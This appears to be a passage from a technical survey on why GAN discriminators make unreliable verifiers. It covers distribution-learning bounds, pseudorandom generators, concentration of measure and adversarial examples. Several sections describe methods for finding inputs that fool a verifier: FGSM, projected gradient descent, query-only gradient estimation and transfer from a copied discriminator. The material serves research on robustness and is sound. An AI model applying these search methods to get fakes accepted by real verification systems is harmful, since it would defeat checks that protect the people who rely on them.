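2. The weights lie in a ball of radius 1 in p dimensions. Choose a finite list of weight settings such that every point of the ball is within ε/(4L) of a setting on the list. A list of (1 + 8L/ε)^p settings is long enough.
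3. Add up the failure probabilities over the list. The length of the list grows exponentially with p, but each failure probability shrinks exponentially with m. The total is therefore tiny once mε²/2 is comfortably larger than p log(1 + 8L/ε).
4. Take any discriminator that is not on the list. Its output differs from that of its nearest neighbour on the list by at most ε/4 at every input, so replacing one with the other changes each of the two averages by at most ε/4. Its averages under μ and μ̂ therefore differ by at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/4 = ε.

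For a discriminator with p = 10^6 weights and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 10^8. With the constants from the four steps and a failure probability of about exp(−p), the bound gives 1.5 billion points if L = 10 and 5.7 billion if L = 10^10. L can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but the bound depends only on its logarithm. A few billion images is far more than the training sets of the time held, but it is small compared with the variety in real images, since forty independent yes-or-no features already have about 10^12 combinations.

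The distributions μ and μ̂ can be far apart by other measures. Let μ be a Gaussian in d dimensions, scaled so that a typical point is about 1 from the centre. Two independent draws are about √2 apart. The probability that a new draw lands within 1.2 of any of the m stored points that make up μ̂ is at most m times a quantity that shrinks exponentially with d. Unless m is exponentially large, nearly all of μ's probability mass must therefore be moved at least 1.2 to reach a stored point. Arora and colleagues conclude that the Wasserstein distance between μ and μ̂ is at least 1.1.

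More training data does not help the discriminator. The corollary compares μ̂ with μ itself, which is equivalent to giving the discriminator unlimited real data. With more examples, training might find a better member of F, but every member of F has nearly the same average under both distributions. The same covering argument also shows that, with enough samples, the neural net distance measured on the samples is within ε of its true value, so a generator that does well in training also does well on new data by this measure. Neither the Wasserstein distance nor the Jensen–Shannon divergence has this property with any polynomial number of samples.

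Arora and colleagues also show that a single network can produce such a distribution. They combine about p/ε² small generators, again up to constants and logarithms, each of which outputs nearly the same point every time. An extra random input selects one generator to supply the output and suppresses the others with a large negative signal. The combined generator has one more layer than the originals and on the order of p²/ε² weights. In the example above, the generator would have about 10^14 weights and the discriminator 10^6. The discriminator can then do little better than answer 1/2. The construction proves that such a generator exists, but not that gradient descent would find it.

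### Small generators against large discriminators

*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence that a larger discriminator is not enough, even when the generator is small. It describes a generator that is much simpler than the discriminators it fools.

Their generator is based on a pseudorandom generator, a cryptographic procedure that stretches a short string of random bits, the seed, into a longer string that efficient tests cannot tell from truly random bits. They assume that *local* pseudorandom generators exist, in which each output bit depends on a fixed number k of seed bits, however long the seed. Specifically, they assume that some local generator stretches m bits to at least m^c bits, for some c > 1, and that no polynomial-size Boolean circuit can distinguish its output from random bits except by a negligible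 margin, one that eventually falls below 1 over any polynomial in m.

For strings of bits, the argument goes like this:

1. A ReLU network of constant size can compute any function of k bits, so a shallow network with one such block for each output bit can carry out the whole procedure.
2. A Boolean circuit of polynomial size can imitate a ReLU discriminator of polynomial size. If the discriminator could tell the generator's output from random bits, so could the circuit, which would contradict the assumption.
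3. A seed of m bits has only 2^m values, so the generator can produce at most 2^m of the 2^d possible output strings. Most of the probability in the uniform distribution therefore has to move to reach them.

Chen and colleagues extend this to continuous data by reading groups of output bits as the binary digits of numbers between 0 and 1 and feeding these numbers into a network that produces the target distribution. A steep function at the input turns Gaussian noise into bits that are almost always exact. The final theorem covers target distributions that a ReLU network of constant depth can generate from uniform noise, if they do not concentrate near a limited number of points. Each such target has a generator of constant depth and polynomial size whose output distribution is at least a constant Wasserstein distance from the target. No ReLU discriminator with polynomial size, depth and Lipschitz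 constant can tell the two distributions apart by more than a negligible margin.

They also tried the construction on a small scale, with a 50-bit seed and a 200-bit output. Each output bit depended on five randomly chosen seed bits, through a rule proposed by the cryptographer Oded Goldreich. The target was the uniform distribution over all 200-bit strings. They trained four discriminators, with one, two, three and four hidden layers of 200 units. On new samples, all four had a higher loss than a discriminator that always answers 1/2.

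The two distributions are very different. The generator can output at most 2^50 strings, and fewer than 2^122 strings lie within 30 bit changes of each. Together these cover less than 2^172 of the 2^200 possible strings, so all but about one string in 270 million differ from every possible output in more than 30 bits. A program given the generator's wiring could recognise its outputs by trying all 2^50 seeds.

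The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee an optimal discriminator. Four failures with one training recipe may reflect optimisation error instead of a limit on what the networks can represent. The theorem depends on an unproven hardness assumption, hence the "(Probably)" in the title. The assumption is standard in cryptography, and several broad families of attack provably fail against Goldreich's construction. Removing the assumption would be very hard, since Chen and colleagues prove that doing so for a generator with only slightly more than linear stretch, even against discriminators of constant depth and slightly more than linear size, would settle long-standing open problems about the power of circuits. They also think ordinary GAN training is unlikely to find such a generator.

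### Counting duplicates in trained GANs

Neither construction shows what trained GANs do. Arora, Risteski and Zhang, in *Do GANs learn the distribution?*, published in 2018, proposed a test based on the birthday paradox, the fact that 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. If a generator picks evenly among N images, a batch of about √N is likely to contain a duplicate. The test has three steps:

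1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Let a program select the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any of them are duplicates.

If batches of s images contain duplicates at least half the time, the estimated support size (the number of distinct images) is about s².

Arora and Zhang's 2017 preprint of this work, *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, reports results for generators trained on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs.

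| Generator | Training images | Batch with duplicates at least half the time | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, a convolutional GAN | CelebA faces | about 400 | 160,000 |
| MIX+DCGAN, a mixture of three DCGANs | CelebA faces | about 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, which also trains an encoder | CelebA faces | about 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars or frogs | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 250,000 |

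The estimates for cars and frogs are below 6,000, the number of real images CIFAR-10 has in each class. The closest training images looked quite different from the duplicates, so the duplicates were not memorised photographs. Using a mixture made no visible difference to the diversity of the faces, although Arora and colleagues had recommended it because it improved Inception Scores.

The size estimates are rough. If a generator samples evenly from N distinct images, the chance of no duplicate among s samples is about exp(−s²/2N), so a 50% chance of a duplicate at s = 400 implies that N is about 115,000. Arora and Zhang also found a 90% chance at s = 640, which implies about 89,000. The published figures may also have changed, since a survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), reports estimates of 640,000 and one million from the later version. If the figure is 640,000, the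 less diverse generator would have produced more distinct faces than there were training images.

*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out that uneven sampling complicates the test. A generator that produces one image 10% of the time will probably repeat it within 20 samples, even if its other images never repeat. Arora and Zhang reply that this would also be a failure. The visual check in the third step guards against false matches but limits the test to sharp images. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaced this check with automatic face recognition and estimated a support size of 60,000 for a generator trained on 20,000 faces. All these figures describe early GANs, not later image generators.

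Arora and Zhang also varied the width of the DCGAN's discriminator. The estimated support grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, which fits the p in p/ε², and then levelled off. They call this a crude first test. The corollary sets no minimum on the support a generator needs, and for a million weights and ε = 0.1 it would allow 10^8 points or more, roughly a thousand times the number measured for faces. Something other than discriminator size may therefore have caused much of the repetition. ALI produced the most diverse faces, but Arora, Risteski and Zhang prove that its training objective cannot rule out a small support either.

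### Discriminators matched to a generator class

Arora and colleagues' corollary leaves the designer to choose between a weak discriminator, which misses a lack of diversity, and a powerful one, which overfits the training sample. To avoid this choice, Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, propose discriminators that only have to distinguish pairs of distributions that the particular class of generators can produce, rather than all pairs. If they can do this well, a GAN can in principle learn the target in Wasserstein distance from a polynomial number of samples.

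A simple case shows why matching helps. Suppose the real data and every generator's output follow Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, with the same known spread and unknown means. Let the discriminators be linear functions with weight vectors of length 1. The largest difference in average score between two such Gaussians is the distance between their means, which is also their Wasserstein distance. Discriminators with only d weights can therefore detect any difference between these distributions. The counterexample μ̂ no longer applies, because no generator in the class can produce a distribution confined to finitely many points.

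The guarantee depends on restricting the generator class. A generator from outside the class could match only the mean of the real data and still fool these linear discriminators. The restriction must also be fairly tight. If Chen and colleagues' assumption holds, no polynomial-size discriminators suffice for the class of all constant-depth, polynomial-size ReLU generators, because that class contains pairs of distributions that are far apart but that such discriminators cannot distinguish. The restriction is harder to justify for a verifier than for a GAN, since a GAN's designer chooses the generator, while people who submit inputs to a verifier can produce them however they like.

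Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, start from a result that seems to contradict the corollary. Two distributions must be identical if the neural net distance between them is exactly zero, even if each discriminator is a single ReLU. If every unit has the same average under both distributions, so does every weighted sum of units. These sums are the one-hidden-layer networks covered by the universal approximation theorems.

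The two results are compatible because the corollary makes the distance small, not zero. A weighted sum of units can have large weights, and these multiply any small difference that remains. Zhang and colleagues calculate what a small distance guarantees for inputs in a d-dimensional ball. They measure the true difference by the bounded Lipschitz distance, which is the largest difference in averages for any function that stays between −1 and 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For single ReLUs, this is at most of order

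d_F^(2/(d + 3))

apart from logarithms. In 100 dimensions, a neural net distance of 0.1 gives 0.1^(2/103), or about 0.96, which is hardly any guarantee. To get this factor down to 0.1, the neural net distance would have to be about 10^(−51.5).

Larger discriminators give a stronger distance because they can represent the same function with smaller weights in the top layer, but they need more data. Zhang and colleagues show that the gap between training and true performance, measured in neural net distance, depends on the complexity of the discriminators and not on the size of the generator. For single-ReLU discriminators, the gap falls as 1/√m, where m is the number of real samples. The corresponding bound in bounded Lipschitz distance falls only as m^(−1/(d + 3)) in d dimensions, even if the generator class contains the real distribution and training is perfect. In 100 dimensions, halving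 this bound takes 2^103 times as many samples.

### Whole distributions and single inputs

All these results compare averages over distributions, whereas a verifier has to judge inputs one at a time. A generator's lack of diversity does not by itself make a verifier's acceptance false. In the corollary's example, every point the generator outputs is a draw from the real data, so if the real data are valid, V equals 1 on all of these points and a verifier is correct to accept them. If "valid" means taken by a camera, for instance, a memorised camera photograph is valid however many times the generator produces it.

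The average scores are informative about a verifier's errors when the generated inputs are invalid. Suppose F includes discriminators that output 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", so that their average score is their acceptance rate. If d_F is at most 0.05 and one of these discriminators accepts 95% of real inputs, it must accept at least 90% of generated ones. These acceptances are correct if the generator has memorised real photographs, but if everything it produces is invalid, the false-acceptance rate on its output is at least 90%.

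Chen and colleagues' generator provides an example of the second kind. Let V be 0 on every string that the generator can produce and 1 on all other strings. Mix truly random strings and generated ones in equal parts. If the average outputs of a class of tests that answer +1 or −1 differ by at most ε between the two sources, a lemma that they take from earlier work on pseudorandomness limits the accuracy of any test in the class to

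1/2 + ε/4 + 2^(m − d − 1)

With m = 50 and d = 200, the last term is 2^(−151). Almost every random string is valid and every generated one is invalid, but a verifier from this class that accepts nearly all the random strings must also accept nearly all the generated ones.

This V is artificial, and Chen and colleagues suggest that such differences may not matter in practice. They argue that if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the output from the target, the output should be good enough for people and for any later use. That is reasonable for synthetic images, but less so for verification, where an input's validity may depend on how it was produced. Someone who has the seed can quickly prove that a string came from the generator, even if no efficient test could detect this from the string alone.

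A small neural net distance also guarantees nothing about isolated inputs because, like the GAN objective, it does not depend on a discriminator's scores where neither distribution has mass.

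## How a small error rate leads to a fooling input

In high dimensions, a small error rate can be enough to put an error close to most inputs, and a search guided by the verifier's own score can often find it. Making errors rare therefore does not reliably keep them far from the inputs an attacker wants to submit, or make them too slow to find.

### Errors close to noisy images

Write an image x₀ as a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and make noisy copies by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Let E be the set of inputs that a network misjudges, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that fall in E. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, bound the distance from a noisy copy to the nearest point of E, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. If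 μ is below 1/2, the median distance is at most

−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

The formula is exact when E is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary then matters, and it is normal with standard deviation σ. For a share μ of the copies to cross the boundary, the boundary must lie −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from x₀, and the median copy is equally far from it. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, no other set with the same share μ is farther from the median copy. Errors scattered in small pockets are therefore at least as close to the median copy as an equal share of errors behind a flat boundary.

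With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the bound is 0.23. The bound does not depend on the number of pixels, but the typical length of the noise, σ√n, does. It is 5.5 for a 32 by 32 colour image and about 39 for a 224 by 224 one. For the larger image, half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, although the noise added to them is about 170 times that distance. Reducing the error rate raises the bound slowly, to only 0.60 at one error in a billion.

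The theorem concerns noisy copies and gives no such guarantee for x₀ itself. A network could misjudge exactly those inputs that lie more than about 39 from x₀, with the cut-off set so that 1% of the noisy copies fall beyond it. The copies would all be close to an error, but x₀ would be about 39 away from one. Ford and colleagues therefore tested whether trained networks resemble this case or the case of a flat boundary. For most test images, the nearest error they could find was about as far from the clean image as a flat boundary would imply. For one photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 from the photograph, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for an error with any wrong label found one at 0.024.

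### The same result in a generator's latent space

The input to a GAN's generator is also usually Gaussian: a latent vector z of k independent standard normal numbers. Suppose D accepts 1% of the generator's images.

1. Let A be the set of latent vectors whose images D accepts. Its probability is 1%, which is Φ(−2.33).
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the vectors within a distance t of A have a probability of at least Φ(−2.33 + t).
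3. At t = 2.33 this is Φ(0), or 1/2. Half of all latent vectors are therefore within 2.33 of an accepted one.
4. If the generator's Lipschitz constant is L, moving z by 2.33 changes the image by at most 2.33L.

The same steps work for other acceptance rates:

| Share of fakes accepted | Distance within which half of latent vectors have an accepted neighbour | Distance for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 |
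| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 6.05 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 |

A latent vector has a typical length of √k. When k is 100, a common choice in early GANs, the length is about 10, and a move of 2.33 may change the image a good deal. When k is 10,000, the length is about 100, and the same move is small. An attacker who only wants some accepted fake can find one without the theorem, by drawing about 100 samples on average. The theorem shows that half of all fakes have an accepted fake nearby in latent space, so the attacker can keep much of the original image if L is small.

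This argument is a one-sided version of a theorem in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) about how far an image must move before a classifier changes its decision in either direction. By the paper's general formula, if a discriminator accepts 1% of images, a move of 2.33L can change 49% of images from rejected to accepted and 1% from accepted to rejected. The paper also gives a simpler formula, under which a move of 2L changes the decision on more than 80% of images. The simpler formula requires that no class contain more than half of the images, so it does not apply to a discriminator that rejects 99%. For that discriminator, the general formula gives 37% for a move of 2L.

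A flat boundary in latent space is again the most robust shape. Fawzi and colleagues compare it with a checkerboard, in which the decision alternates between cells of width 1. In 100 dimensions, a latent move of 0.05 can change the decision for at least 99% of points on the checkerboard, but for only 4% if the boundary is flat and passes through the centre.

Fawzi and colleagues compared the theoretical limit with real classifiers. Using a generator with 100 latent dimensions trained on photographs of house numbers, they calculated that any classifier could be fooled on at least a quarter of the images by a change of at most 36% of the typical image's length. For three trained networks, the corresponding figure was about 3% when the altered image had to come from the generator, and between 0.4% and 1.4% when any alteration was allowed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the limit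 was 10% and the measured values were below 1%. The networks were much easier to fool than the theorem requires, though the researchers think that a conservative estimate of the generator's smoothness may account for some of the difference.

### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), study a task in which the correct answer is known at every point. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the network must classify which sphere it is on. If the outer sphere counts as valid, a misclassified point on the inner sphere is a false acceptance.

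The theorem shows that if a network misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. Errors are farthest away on average when they form a cap around one pole. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's area is close to the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area extends almost to the equator. For μ = 0.01 and n = 500, the formula gives an average distance of about 0.10.

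In the experiment, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units was trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points, half from each sphere. But a gradient search confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. An error rate of one in 10 million would allow an average distance as large as about 0.23, so 0.18 is consistent with the 20 million correct answers. The same search found no errors in networks trained on data with fewer than 100 dimensions, although it might have missed some.

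Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose hidden units square their inputs. With enough units, this network can represent the correct answer exactly, and it did so when trained on unlimited data. When trained on a million examples, it again made no mistakes on 20 million new points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range needed for perfect accuracy, and a search could find errors. The approximation error was zero, so these errors came from training on a finite sample.

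A version of the network with 1,000 units in 2,000 dimensions had half the units needed to be right everywhere, yet its estimated error rates on the inner and outer spheres were 10⁻²¹ and 10⁻⁹. A simplified rule with the same limitation shows why the average and worst case differ so much. The rule adds up the squares of 1,000 of the 2,000 coordinates and accepts a point if the sum exceeds 0.65. Typical points give sums very close to 0.5 on the inner sphere and 0.845 on the outer one. But an attacker can raise the sum from 0.5 to 0.65 by moving a point about 0.15 along the inner sphere, towards the coordinates that the rule uses.

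### Concentrated spaces in general

In some high-dimensional spaces, such as spheres and spaces with a Gaussian distribution, any set that holds a fair share of the probability is close to nearly all other points. This property is called concentration of measure. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove a result that covers all such spaces. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of the probability. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), then more than half of all inputs are within b of an error.

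The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at least half of the inputs are farther than b from every error, and call this set S. Since S holds at least half of the probability, at most a share α(b) of the inputs are farther than b from S. The errors have a larger share than that, so at least one error is within b of S, which contradicts the definition of S. More than half of the inputs are therefore within b of an error, and all but at most a share α(b₂) are within b + b₂ of one.

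The result also covers strings, with distance counted as the number of symbols changed. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of strings made of 10,000 independently drawn symbols. A bound that Mahloujifar and colleagues quote from Talagrand implies that at least half of all such strings are within 231 changes of an accepted one, or 2.3% of their length. The symbols in real text are not independent, so this figure doesn't automatically apply to a discriminator for sentences.

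### Following the gradient

Existence theorems do not say which way to move, and random trials seldom find out. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an input at a distance ε from a flat boundary and a random change drawn from a ball of radius δ. The probability that the change crosses the boundary is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

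For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and δ = 10ε, this is about one in 10 million. This agrees with the result of Ford and colleagues. For images of this size, their noise was 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary, and 1% of the noisy copies cross the boundary at that length.

Sutton and colleagues also tested random changes on trained networks. For pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, a gradient attack fooled the network on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images. Random changes up to five times the length of the attack's change fooled the network at least once on 2.6% of the images, and those up to ten times its length did so on 41%, so random testing still missed most of the vulnerable images. The 41% figure is far above what the formula allows for a flat boundary, so either the boundaries curve towards the images or the attack missed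 closer errors.

The gradient supplies the missing direction. Let s(x) be the discriminator's score before the final sigmoid. Its gradient ∇ₓs(x) lists how fast the score rises as each pixel value increases. If an attacker may change each value by at most ε, the change that raises a linear score most is to move every value by ε in the direction that its gradient entry indicates. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

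x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓs(x))

The gain is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For example, a linear score might have a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 on each pixel value, and each value might change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

| Number of pixel values | Rise in score, signs from the gradient | Typical change in score, random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0039 | 0.00039 |
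| 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.0039 |
| 150,528 (224 × 224, colour) | 5.9 | 0.015 |

In the last row, the image's score rises from −3 to 2.9, which raises the sigmoid's output from 5% to 95%. Each of the 150,528 changes is too small to see, but they all push the score in the same direction. If their signs were random, most of them would cancel out. The example assumes that the weights stay the same size as the image grows. If the weights shrink in inverse proportion to the number of pixel values, the total change in score no longer grows.

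A neural network's gradient changes from place to place, so one large step can overshoot or lose its direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. Despite the name, it climbs when the aim is to raise a score:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + a sign(∇ₓs(xₜ)))

1. Start from the original image or a random point near it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move each value by a small step a.
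3. Apply Π, which returns any value that has gone outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one.
4. Stop when the verifier accepts, or after a fixed number of steps.

The projection depends on what the attacker must preserve. Gilmer and colleagues took up to 1,000 steps, rescaling the point after each one to keep it on its sphere. An attacker searching among a generator's images can apply the same procedure to z, using the gradient of s(G(z)) and keeping z within a chosen distance of its starting value. GAN training also backpropagates through D, but uses the gradient to adjust the generator's weights rather than a single input.

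Sutton and colleagues prove that the gradient gives the shortest route across the boundary for a linear classifier. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, where finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for every case. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a verifier is safe. Some proposed defences only made the gradients vanish, which deprived the search of a direction but did not remove the errors. Ford and colleagues found that several of these defences did not reduce errors in random noise either.

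### Searching with the score alone

An attacker who can't see the network's weights can still estimate the gradient from the scores. For each entry of the gradient, the attacker raises and lowers one input value by a small amount h and divides the difference in score by 2h. A full estimate takes two queries per value, or 301,056 for the large colour image above, but only 200 if the attacker varies the 100 latent numbers of a generator. More crudely, the attacker can try random changes and keep those that raise the score, since each query gives some information even if the verifier still rejects the input. A verifier that answers only "accept" or "reject" reveals less, but an attacker can start from an accepted input and move it towards the desired one, undoing any step the verifier rejects.

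An attacker can also search for a fooling input on their own copy of the discriminator. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if two classifiers disagree on few of a generator's images, and neither puts more than about half of them in one class, most images have a small change that alters both decisions. A fooling input found on the copy could therefore plausibly work on the original too, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that a search on the copy would find the shared change.

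### What the theorems need

All the existence results assume an error set with positive probability under a stated distribution. Approximation error alone does not guarantee one. The sigmoid in the earlier example differed from V but made no wrong decisions, so its error set was empty. A network may also be wrong only in a region that neither the noise nor the generator ever reaches. The theorems then give no distance to the error set, although a gradient search might still reach it. Applying the theorems requires measuring how often the verifier errs under the stated distribution.

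If a verifier errs only by rejecting valid inputs, like the polygon drawn inside the disc, being close to an error does not help anyone pass off an invalid input. Even a nearby input that the verifier accepts may be valid, because the isoperimetric inequality applies to every set, including the set of valid inputs. For example, if 1% of a generator's images were valid, half of its latent vectors would lie within 2.33 of one that produces a valid image. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) therefore separates results about changed predictions from results about true errors.

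For a verifier, the error rate that matters is the false-acceptance rate, and the altered input must remain invalid. Changes in latent space always meet this condition if "valid" means taken by a camera, because everything the generator outputs is then invalid. If validity depends on what the image shows, changing z may also change V.

### Whether natural images are concentrated

Natural images need not behave like Gaussian noise, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether they are concentrated. Gilmer and colleagues had already found a reason to doubt it in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They constructed a half-space that contained 1% of the images and was 6.59 away from the images on average. An ordinary trained network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Its errors could have been as rare and as far away as the half-space, so the error rate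 did not force them to be so close.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this idea into a general method. It searches for a set that contains at least a given share of the data, with as few other images as possible close enough for an attacker to move into it. If there are few such images, a classifier with that error rate could in principle make all its errors inside the set and leave most images safe from attack. They found that in most settings the best trained classifiers were much less robust than concentration allows.

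Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, improved the search by using half-spaces as the candidate sets. For CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, their estimate of the share of images an imperfect classifier could protect rose from about 82% to above 93%. They conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on the image benchmarks they tested. They did not produce a classifier this robust, and training one may be much harder than showing that a suitable error set exists. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that such estimates should take into account the images' labels, which concentration ignores.

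These measurements weaken the argument for natural images but not the latent-space result, since latent vectors are Gaussian by design. If the generator's Lipschitz constant is large, though, a small change to a latent vector can produce a completely different image, and the nearby accepted fake may be of little use to the attacker. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people really are hard to fool with small changes, no smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images, because their theorem would apply to human judgement too.

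### Predictive but brittle features

If concentration does not force errors to be so close to natural images, their closeness must have another cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes these errors to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that people do not perceive and small changes can reverse. A network trained for accuracy tends to use them because they improve its predictions. A small perturbation can then remove the patterns typical of one class and add those of another.

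Two experiments support this account. In one, researchers built a dataset that retained only robust features, and networks trained on it in the ordinary way gained some resistance to attack. In the other, they altered images so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each image with the network's incorrect class. To a person, these images look mislabelled, such as a picture of a dog with the label "cat". A new network trained on them nevertheless classified unaltered images well, so the perturbations must have contained information that is useful for classifying real images.

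Later papers dispute how far this explanation applies. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some fooling inputs exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way that natural features are, since a model should be able to learn good representations from useful features alone.

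This account fits discriminators well because they can also rely on features unrelated to validity, as in the earlier odd-number example. If the feature is a faint regular texture that a generator leaves in its images, removing the texture makes a fake image pass without making it more valid. The partial sum in the spheres example is similar. It separates random points almost perfectly, but a small deliberate move makes it misclassify a point. The two explanations are compatible. Concentration limits how far typical inputs can be from errors of a given total probability, and non-robust features explain why a trained network's errors may be much closer than that limit.

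## Attacks on GAN discriminators and training that resists them

Small, deliberate changes to an input fool GAN discriminators, just as they fool ordinary classifiers. Researchers who studied this mostly wanted better generators, so after making a discriminator more robust, they tended to measure the quality of the generated images. Fewer measured how easily a rejected fake can be changed so that the discriminator accepts it, which is what matters for a verifier.

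### Attacks on real photographs

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial symmetric GANs*, used full access to an ordinary discriminator's weights to attack it. They changed each pixel value in real images by at most 1/255, too little for a person to notice, and the discriminator misclassified the altered images. Their networks take pixel values from −1 to 1. If the 1/255 is also on this scale, it is half of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so such a file could not store the altered images exactly.

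These false rejections don't help anyone pass off a fake, but Liu and colleagues cared about them because the gradient an attacker follows also determines how the generator changes its images. When they plotted this gradient for photographs of faces, it looked like noise for the ordinary discriminator but showed the outlines of the face for one trained on attacked photographs. They infer that an ordinary generator partly learns from noise that has no meaning to a person.

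They also argue that GAN training already includes attacks on fakes. A small step of size η in the generator's weights changes an image G(z) by approximately

−η M Mᵀ ∇ₓJ

where M lists how fast each pixel value changes with each weight, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the GAN objective with respect to the image. An attacker who could change the pixels freely would move along −∇ₓJ. The factor M Mᵀ limits the move to changes that the generator can make but, for a single image, never turns it against the attacker's direction. In the next round, the discriminator trains on fakes that have moved slightly in its own blind spots. Real photographs stay the same throughout, so the discriminator gets no such practice on them.

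The remedy is to attack the real photographs as well. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Update the discriminator on real and generated images as usual, and keep the gradient with respect to the real ones.
2. Change every pixel value of the real images by 1/255 in the direction that lowers J. This is the fast gradient sign method.
3. Update the discriminator again, with the attacked photographs still labelled as real.
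4. Update the generator as usual.

Liu and colleagues judged the result by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To calculate it, one passes real and generated images through a pre-trained image classifier and fits a Gaussian to the classifier's internal features for each set. With means μ_r and μ_g and covariance matrices Σ_r and Σ_g,

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. It measures the generator's images, and the discriminator plays no part in the calculation, so a better FID does not show that the discriminator has become a more accurate verifier.

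With a DCGAN, the extra steps lowered the FID from 28.60 to 26.54 and raised the training time per epoch from 19.8 to 26.4 seconds. Attacking the fakes too lowered the FID only to 26.24 and raised the time to 30.6 seconds. Liu and colleagues decided that this wasn't worth the extra time, and pointed out that the generator supplies unlimited fakes, while real photographs are in short supply. Their choice is sensible if the aim is a good generator, but a verifier's designer would weigh it differently, because the step they left out is the one that trains the discriminator to keep rejecting altered fakes.

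Labelling attacked photographs as real is also correct only if the attack leaves them valid. Liu and colleagues warn that a large perturbation degrades the photographs, so the discriminator learns to accept degraded images.

### Fooling inputs that the generator can produce

Li, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, study attacks in the direction that matters more for verification. Suppose the discriminator rejects a generated image G(z). They define a fooling input as another generated image, G(z′), that the discriminator accepts and that lies within a distance δ of the rejected one:

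‖G(z′) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ

If "valid" means taken by a camera, accepting G(z′) is a false acceptance. The definition resembles the earlier result about latent space, except that it limits how far the image moves rather than z. The definition also covers only some of the possible attacks, because an attacker who can edit pixels directly can choose from many more images than the generator can produce.

Li and colleagues plot the share of generated images that have such a neighbour for several GANs trained on CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.1 and results averaged over three runs. They describe the share as large and unstable under ordinary training and low and stable under their own method, without giving percentages. The distance is also hard to interpret because they don't specify the norm. On a scale from −1 to 1, a change of 0.1 in every pixel value is about 13 brightness levels out of 255 and could be visible.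 A Euclidean distance of 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, is only about a quarter of one level per value.

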